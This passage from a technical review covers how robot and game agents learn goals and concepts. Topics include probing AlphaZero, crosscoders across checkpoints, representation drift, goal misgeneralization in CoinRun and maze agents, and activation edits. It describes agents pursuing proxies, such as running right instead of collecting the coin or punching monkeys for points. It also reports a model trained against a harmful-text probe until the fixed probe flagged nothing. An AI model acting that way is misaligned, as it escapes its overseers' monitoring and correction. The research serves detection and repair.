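Even when a robot has the right features, demonstrations may not show which ones matter. If someone always keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature or ignore it. It then names the features people seem to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

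Merker and colleagues had twelve people teach a physical robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, performed its current plan first, or named the feature it had neglected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Much of this small difference came from how the software weighted the new demonstrations, and the differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. The researchers also had the robot always name the right feature, so they tested its ability to find neglected features only in simulation.

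Related systems use the same kinds of information differently. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the state matter for an instruction and clarifies ambiguous wording. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detects neglected features and uses this information to correct the robot's beliefs and to direct people's attention when they compare behaviours. Like Merker and colleagues' method, it assumes that someone has already supplied a list of candidate features, so neither method could detect that a feature such as "distance to the laptop" was missing from its list.

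### How many labels a person must provide

Some agents translate each image into named concepts, such as "the door is open", and choose actions based only on those concepts. People can read and correct the concepts, but someone has to label example images so that the agent uses each name correctly. An earlier training method used 1 to 15 million labelled images per task. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, trained agents that reached nearly the maximum reward with 300 to 500 labelled images in three simple tasks, 3,000 in the video game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong.

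The method alternates between learning concepts and learning behaviour. The agent acts and collects images, and several models predict the concepts in them. A labeller then labels the images on which the predictions differ most. The agent updates its concepts, freezes them and practises its behaviour until the next round. Repeated rounds matter because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. In a pole-balancing task, using all the labels in a single round cut the reward from 100 percent of the maximum to 53 percent.

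These totals understate the work involved, because each label covers every concept in an image. A task with a key and a door had 12 concepts, so 300 labels meant 3,600 separate values. The games' own software supplied the labels. Even at ten seconds per image, a person would need about 14 hours to label the images for Pong. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did the labelling, the agent reached 83 and 88 percent of the maximum reward in two tasks but less than 25 percent in the other three. Newer models may do better.

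The list of concepts stayed the same throughout. If the fruit robot added "ripe" to its list, someone would have to label examples of ripeness, and label more as the robot came across new kinds of fruit.

### Correcting the representation again and again

The closest test of repeated changes comes from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). It describes FLEX, a system in which GPT-4o edits a robot's features in response to spoken-style corrections that people type. It can add a feature, widen an existing one to cover more objects, or remove one. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. In one test, a robot carrying coffee goes through five stages:

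1. There is only a bowl on the table. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and FLEX adds a feature for avoiding it.
3. The bowl and laptop overlap, and the robot's attraction to the bowl distorts its path. The person tells it to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes that feature.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, although it has no feature for the phone, and the person sees nothing wrong.
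5. The laptop is gone, and the robot no longer avoids the phone. After another correction, FLEX widens "laptop" to all electronic devices.

The researchers scored the features from each stage on all five stages to test whether earlier instructions still work after later edits. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring well, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. Simpler tests on a grid, with one correction each, show why a robot needs several kinds of edit. A score of 1 means the robot took the best possible path.

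| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a wider feature | Needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with many features and removes some | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the whole list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In separate trials, adding features went wrong 8.6 percent of the time, widening them 5.7 percent, and removing them 3.8 percent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit. Scores were still high, so many such errors probably do little harm in these small worlds.

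Twelve people also tried FLEX and two of the other methods in one-hour sessions, giving each method five corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour alone. The researchers had told them which preference to teach and shown them the ideal path. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works less well for unusual preferences. If an owner wanted to protect one old laptop but didn't mind coffee near the phone, widening the feature to include the phone would be a mistake.

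In these tests, FLEX changed the robot's features only when a person corrected it, and every feature was code that looked up properties such as "electronic". The designers had attached these properties to the objects, so their meaning stayed fixed. A robot that built its own categories would need a learned detector for "electronic", and later training could change which objects the detector picked out. Researchers could test this by retraining the detector between stages and repeating the scoring. They would need to include scenes with only a phone, because a robot that no longer recognised phones but still recognised laptops would look safe whenever the phone lay beside a laptop.

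## Measuring how concepts form and move during training

Researchers can repeat old tests after each change, as the FLEX researchers did, to see whether an instruction has stopped working, but only in the scenes they thought to test. They can also look inside the network at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. So far they have mostly done this with game-playing programs and language models.

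### How to train a probe

To find out whether the fruit robot's latents encode ripeness, an engineer could show it photographs of fruit, record the latents z for each one, and have someone label the fruit's ripeness c. A probe then predicts the label from a weighted sum of the latents:

g(z) = w·z + b

The engineer picks the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest squared error on the labelled photographs, without changing the robot's network. The next step is to test the probe on new photographs. The usual score is

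r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

The probe needs to be simple. A large network could learn to recognise ripeness by itself from almost any encoding of the photographs, so we would learn little about the robot from its success. If a weighted sum of the latents is enough to predict ripeness, the latents must already contain it in an accessible form.

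### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to chart when during training, and in which layers, human chess concepts could be read from its network.

The researchers trained AlphaZero for 1 million steps. Many of the concepts they tested for came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. For every concept, they fitted a separate probe to each of the network's 20 layers at each checkpoint they examined. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on only some of the 16,384 activations in a layer. They took positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000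 positions to train each probe and usually 30,000 to test it.

They also fitted probes to the raw board, to an untrained network, and with random labels. These controls matter because some concepts are easy to compute from the board, and even an untrained network can make a concept easier for a probe to read by representing the board with more variables.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically increased over the first ten layers and then levelled off. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that from step 64,000 onwards, probes for Stockfish's overall score of a position reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. So a learner with no human examples developed variables closely related to many human concepts,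 which is some evidence for the convergence that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. A kitchen would be a harder test, because chess has fixed rules and a board that people designed.

The network's play changed at about the same time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, while the version from step 32,000 valued them well. The later version won all 100 games between the two.

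McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The value of the pieces on the board mattered early, while king safety and mobility became much more important only from about step 32,000. An engineer could use the same method to track how much "ripe" contributes to the fruit robot's estimate of future reward, since that contribution can grow or disappear while the concept stays readable.

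### What a probe's score can hide

Probes for Stockfish's threat score became more accurate during training and then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have started to encode threats in a form that a weighted sum can't capture, or its assessment of how serious a threat is may have diverged from Stockfish's. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop across the layers of another chess network, where early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy but deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

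A falling score is therefore hard to interpret. If the fruit robot learned to judge ripeness better than the person who labelled the photographs, its latents might match the labels less closely. The owner would probably welcome that change, but couldn't tell it from forgetting by the score alone.

A high score can also mislead. If every ripe apple in the photographs is red, a probe for ripeness may be detecting colour, and new photographs from the same kitchen wouldn't expose the mistake. Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it. Jiang and colleagues' robots encoded the newly named object but reached for the old one. Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing its internal activity and observing what it does.

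McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes at every checkpoint, which is the most important limitation for someone who has already attached a goal to a latent. Their charts show when a concept could be read from some weighted sum of activations, but that sum could have used completely different activations each time. The probe scores can therefore stay high while a stored goal fails, as can Bobu and colleagues' alignment score.

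### Concepts that people don't have

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has defined. The fruit robot might develop a useful concept we have no word for, such as a combination of weight and softness that predicts how fruit will roll. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts without human labels.

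When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. For example, if z⁺ is (2, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 3), the direction (1, 0) qualifies because 2 is greater than 1, but (0, 1) does not. Among the directions that qualified, they chose one that used as few activations as possible. They also looked for concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoided, for which the inequality is reversed.

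Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each direction better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

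Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
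| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 percent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate this effect from learning the particular concepts.

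If the result holds up, an owner could learn what one of the robot's unnamed concepts means by studying well-chosen examples, then decide whether it matters to their request. But world champions are unusually good at this kind of learning, and even they missed about half of the puzzles.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds many candidate concepts at once. It converts a larger network's activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Researchers name the features by looking at which inputs activate them most strongly. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used this method in *The Birth of Knowledge* to study language models at different training checkpoints, and found fairly clear points at which particular kinds of concept emerged.

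If an engineer trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, their lists of features won't correspond. Feature 12 might respond to apples in one list and to shadows in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one shared list for several checkpoints. For an input x, let a_t(x) be the network's activity at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σₜ E_t a_t(x) + b)

and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activity as

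â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t

Each checkpoint has its own matrices E_t and D_t, but all checkpoints share the feature list f(x). The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction errors and penalises the crosscoder for using many features.

Column i of D_t is the direction that represents feature i at checkpoint t. Its length measures how strongly the feature is present there. With only two latents, the results for three features might look like this:

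| Feature | Direction at early checkpoint | Direction at late checkpoint | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Appeared |
| Apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Rotated by 90 degrees |
| Red blob | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Vanished |

A goal that used the first latent to detect apples would now detect stems. Probes fitted separately at each checkpoint could still detect apples both times, so their scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

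*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints saved during the training of two Pythia language models. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same point, most features changed direction so sharply that their old and new directions were almost perpendicular. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions were still partly similar to those just after the change.

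Most features that emerged lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Since 11 of the 32 checkpoints came before step 1,000, a feature that formed at that step and lasted this long survived almost to the end of training. This is encouraging for attaching a goal to a feature after the early upheaval, provided developers track the feature's direction. Simple features, such as those that respond to the previous word, tended to form earlier than complex ones, but the correlation was moderate (0.31).

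A feature can also persist while another takes over its function. Ge and colleagues studied how one model predicted the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features that mark or end phrases like "near the desk" each contributed most at different points in training. Someone monitoring only the first could have mistaken its declining influence for a loss of the model's ability to predict the right verb.

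### Changes that continue after performance levels off

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to compare two or three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the grammatically correct word. They expressed the size of that effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total across those checkpoints. If removing a feature has an effect of 0.2 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at the other, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75.

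Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90 percent in the first 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, then stayed about the same until 286 billion. These two checkpoints shared many important features, but many others mattered mainly at one of them. Early features often detected particular words or word fragments, while later ones detected broader grammatical groups. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features that worked in several languages replaced some that had worked in only one.

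These changes resemble the redescription that Karmiloff-Smith says begins once performance is stable. The comparison is loose because a language model keeps receiving new text and reducing its prediction error even when its score on one grammar test stops improving.

The results depend on which checkpoints researchers choose. A detector for the word "woman" had 55 percent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10 percent at 4 billion and 34 percent at 286 billion. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have hidden the dip. The shares also don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would appear to be shared equally between the two checkpoints.

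### How a crosscoder can miss a change in meaning

Because the crosscoder uses one feature list for all checkpoints, it can easily represent a concept that changes direction. It has more trouble with a concept whose meaning gradually changes. Suppose a variable for red fruit at an early checkpoint slowly becomes one for ripe fruit. Of 1,000 photographs, 500 show red fruit, and the fruit is unripe in only 5 of those. The crosscoder could use two features, a red-fruit feature that fades and a ripe-fruit feature that grows. But its list holds a limited number of features, and separating these two would improve the reconstruction of only 5 photographs. It might therefore show a single feature throughout training, and the engineer would conclude that nothing important had changed.

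Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages crosscoders from merging unrelated features, since a merged feature would activate at the wrong times and make the reconstruction worse. That argument is weaker for two concepts that almost always occur together. They also found that, in rare cases, a crosscoder split one concept into several features with slightly different patterns of activity. To check for merging or splitting, the engineer could compare the checkpoints on many photographs of red unripe fruit and ripe green fruit.

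Both crosscoder studies used language models. Applying the method to a developing robot would require showing every checkpoint the same observations, including some that earlier checkpoints had never encountered. A feature might then appear to be missing from an early checkpoint only because the robot had not yet experienced the situation.

### When an old probe stops working

An engineer can check whether a stored goal still works by comparing an old, unchanged probe with a newly fitted one on the same photographs.

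| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The old weights still read the concept |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The concept has moved |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The network has lost the concept or encodes it in a more complicated way |

A probe must be reliable to begin with, or its later failure will be meaningless. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Researchers fitted probes on an unmodified language model using 1,600 statements, kept the probes that passed an accuracy threshold, and checked that they generalised. They then applied the same probes to fine-tuned versions of the model to measure how far the representation had drifted.

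*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that drift reduced probes to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or mixing the activity along roughly 16 to 64 directions. With another training method, newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so the network had lost the information as well as moving it.

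A concept can also shift without rotating. Suppose a probe gives ripe fruit an average score of 2 and unripe fruit −2, with the boundary at 0. If further training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The old probe now classifies typical ripe fruit as unripe, although the two groups are as far apart as before and a new boundary at −3 would separate them. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model against a probe for harmful text and saw a similar failure. The fixed probe eventually flagged nothing, while probes that they kept refitting rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Training against a probe rewards changes that make the probe fail, so ordinary learning may cause less damage.

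*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes still worked after models had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. A probe reads only one direction in a space with many dimensions, so much of the space can rotate without ruining the probe. The paper also considered models trained only by reinforcement learning, which would be more relevant to agents. But the activity of the available checkpoints typically differed from that of the original models by an angle of only about one degree or less, so the researchers couldn't test whether a probe would survive a larger change.

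Measurements on robots need extra care because neighbouring camera frames are almost identical, so a probe could do well by matching a frame to a similar one in its training data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) probes for the positions of an object and the robot's wrist in policies that learn a series of tasks, and it tests each probe on whole episodes left out of that probe's training data. When a probe has to extrapolate, its r² can fall far below zero, which means it does worse than always predicting the average. The paper reports any score below −1 as −1.

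### Translating new latents into old ones

Like a probe, a reward predictor often computes a number from a weighted sum of latents. Unlike a stale probe, which misinforms the engineer, a stale reward predictor can change what the robot does.

Suppose the fruit robot has two latents, ripeness and size, and its reward predictor has weights (1, 0), so the predictor rewards the robot for choosing ripe fruit. Retraining the encoder then swaps the two latents, but nobody updates the weights.

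| Fruit | Old latents | Old reward | New latents | Reward with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ripe apple | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 |
| Large unripe apple | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 |

The robot now prefers the large unripe apple. Its latents contain the same information as before, so a newly fitted probe for ripeness would score perfectly.

As with the alignment map in the purpose framework, the engineer can repair the predictor by running both encoders on the same photographs. Each photograph gives a pair of latent vectors, z from the old encoder and z′ from the new one. The method of least squares then finds the matrix M that minimises

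Σ ‖Mz′ − z‖²

over all the photographs. In this example, the two apples are enough to determine M exactly:

M = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps the latents back. The old reward is w·z, so the reward in terms of the new latents is w·(Mz′), which equals (Mᵀw)·z′. With w = (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1), and the two apples get their original rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

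For a robot with 500 latents, the engineer would need at least 500 suitably varied photographs, and more in practice to average out noise. If the latents could also shift, the engineer would add a constant vector to the formula. The engineer must also have kept the old encoder or a record of its outputs.

### Describing latents by comparison

Relative representations avoid fitting a new map each time. The engineer chooses a fixed set of observations, called anchors, and describes every other observation by how similar its latent vector is to the anchors' latent vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

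For example, suppose the anchors are photographs of an apple and a lime, with latents (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new piece of fruit has latents (0.6, 0.8). Its similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If a retrained encoder swaps the two coordinates, it changes the vectors for the anchors and the fruit in the same way, so the similarities stay the same. A reward predictor that takes these similarities as input would need no repair.

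This works for swaps and rotations but not for every change. If the new encoder doubles the first latent instead, the fruit moves to (1.2, 0.8), and its similarities become about 0.83 and 0.55. This limitation matters in practice because rotation accounted for only about half of the drift in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. The least-squares method would handle the doubling correctly.

Researchers have tested both approaches by "stitching" one agent's encoder to another agent's controller, which chooses actions, and checking whether the combination can act without further training. *R3L* (2024) reports that agents trained from different random starting points develop latents too different for their parts to be connected directly. With relative representations, encoders and controllers from separate agents could work together. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives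 the example of a racing game whose background can change colour. A controller trained with one background can use an encoder trained with another.

While an agent is still learning, the latents of its anchors also change at every training step. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how the R3L method uses a moving average of each anchor's latents so that the reference points change slowly. This helps a controller learn alongside its encoder, but it doesn't by itself protect a goal stored months earlier, because slow changes can add up.

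SAPS, the method in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), estimates a map between the latent spaces of already trained agents. Designers don't have to build relative representations into the agents from the start, which would make SAPS easier to use on an existing robot. It worked well in a racing game but less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

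These tests are close to what the fruit robot needs, since connecting an old reward predictor to a new encoder is also a kind of stitching. But their measure of success was how well the combined agent played. A good driving score means the translation preserved what the controller usually needs, but it may be weak evidence that the translation preserved a variable that matters only once in a thousand laps.

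### Good average fits that fail on rare states

Suppose the fruit robot's old encoder has eleven latents. Ten describe ordinary properties such as size and position, each with a variance of 1. The last is 1 for mouldy fruit and 0 otherwise, and 10 of the engineer's 1,000 photographs show mould. The new encoder preserves the ordinary properties perfectly but doesn't encode mould.

The best least-squares map recovers the ten ordinary latents and sets the mould latent to 0.01, its average, for every photograph. The variance of the mould latent is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the map accounts for 99.9 percent of the total variance. An engineer who saw only that figure would probably accept the translation. But if the old reward predictor subtracted 10 points for mouldy fruit, the translated one would subtract 0.1 points from every piece, and the robot would be penalised no more for packing mouldy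 fruit in a lunchbox than for packing fresh fruit.

The robot may also meet such errors more often than the photographs suggest, because in seeking the highest translated reward it favours situations where the translation overestimates the old reward. Wentworth and Lorell's bound for natural latents has the same weakness.

A probe's large errors can share a cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 percent of test positions where one of their best probes differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They suspect that AlphaZero's network partly looks ahead during an exchange of pieces, while Stockfish leaves this to its search, so the probe's errors may reflect a real difference between the two programs. The probe's high average score did not reveal that the disagreements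 were concentrated in such important positions.

The engineer should therefore test a translation separately on the states the goal is about, using photographs collected for that purpose. It also helps to compare the old and translated rewards directly, since a large error in a latent does no harm if the goal doesn't depend on that latent. If the new latents encode mould weakly, giving the mouldy photographs more weight in the fit may recover it. If they don't encode it at all, the engineer has to retrain the encoder to recognise mould.

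## Testing what a trained agent's goal is tied to

Probes can show that the fruit robot's latents encode mould, but not that the robot uses this information when it chooses fruit. To test this, researchers can rearrange the environment so that two possible goals lead to different behaviour, or edit the network's activity while it runs.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, which they did by rearranging the environment. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a game called CoinRun, and it kept running to the right-hand end after they moved the coin. The agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of every level, so the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so it was moving right rather than heading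 for the wall.

The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to predict high reward near the wall, although only the coin had ever earned a reward. An engineer who inferred the fruit robot's goal from its value estimates could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who watched it sort fruit.

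Counting how often an agent gets the coin can also mislead, because an agent can get it without aiming for it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a script that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its path.

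Later work found that modest variety in training can prevent this failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues widened the corner region where the cheese could be, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose the fruit robot's return in each kitchen lies between 0 and 1, and only one training kitchen in 200 contains a green apple. A robot that sorts by colour loses at most 1 in that kitchen and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most 0.005. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible can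 therefore produce this robot, even if its owner will later buy only green apples.

The alternative from Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses regret, which is the best possible return in a situation minus the agent's own return. An adversary keeps choosing the kitchens where regret is highest, so a robot that sorts by colour will face green apples until it learns to handle them. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best result on this test also comes within 0.01 of the best return in any mix of those kitchens. In grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but they sometimes failed.

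The proof assumes that the designer can create the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them. If nobody thought to include green apples in the simulator, the adversary can't choose them.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a network represents its target. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the top-right five-by-five squares of the maze.

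The agent's goal depended on the situation, so it is too simple to say that it learned to go to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close.

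About halfway through the network, the activity is arranged in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that became active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the decision mainly through the cheese's position, but other information they carried also affected it.

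The researchers then removed the cheese and raised one of 32,768 activations, at a chosen point in one channel, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. For example, a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

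These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.65, the agent has only about a 1 percent chance of following the path without a wrong turn, although it may recover from a mistake. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese in a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

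Mini and colleagues recorded how activity in the agent's network changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change usually made the agent behave as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese more.

If the fruit robot also tracked apples in several channels, its goal might survive a change to one of them. But an engineer who checked only the channel they knew about could miss a change in the others. Mini and colleagues studied one network after training, and further training could have changed what a channel did.

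### Rerouting a plan in Sokoban

Agents also represent what they are about to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers didn't give it an explicit world model to plan with.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also answer "never". They predicted much better from the network's activity than from the raw board. Their predictions often formed routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before it moved.

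To test whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. If g is the network's activity for a square and w is the probe's weight vector for a particular answer, the edit replaces g with

g + w

They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

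| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors clearly did better on average. The agent was using the routes that the probes had found.

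Bush and colleagues also examined checkpoints taken every million steps during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the agent's plan and how many more puzzles the agent solved if it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures rose together, which suggests that the agent began to benefit from thinking time once it could represent a plan. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers made their edits only in the finished agent.

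The edits changed the route but not the goal, since the agent still had to put every box on a target. A similar edit might send the fruit robot's arm around the other side of a bowl, but it wouldn't show whether the robot chooses a crate by the fruit's colour or its kind.

If an edit to the fruit robot's "ripe" feature had no effect, the engineer couldn't conclude that the robot ignores ripeness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar result in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a goal on a grid. Researchers replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a version of the task in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The two versions had different best moves, and the model had chosen well in both, yet none of 456 edits changed its move. The model must have used the positions somehow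 to choose well in both versions, so the edits probably missed part of the mechanism.

### A Pong player that followed its opponent

Designers can avoid this search by making the agent choose actions using only named concepts, as Ye and colleagues did with labelled images. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such agents for nine Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Software lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and fixed functions compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that people can read. The agents scored at least about as well as ordinary deep networks.

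In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle mainly by the height of its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball was above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more dependable cue.

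Delfosse and colleagues tested whether their agent depended on seeing the opponent by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep networks. The explanation for those networks had looked reasonable, because a common method of highlighting the important parts of an image had marked the ball and both paddles.

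The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, and the agent then learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible. In another game, Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. Removing a concept wouldn't have fixed that, so the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, and the agent began to complete the level.

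Both corrections relied on concepts the designers supplied, with object positions read from the game's memory. If the fruit robot had built its own variables, its owner might not find one called "colour" to delete. Deleting colour could also cause harm, because the robot may need it to judge ripeness.

### Listing the possible readings of a goal

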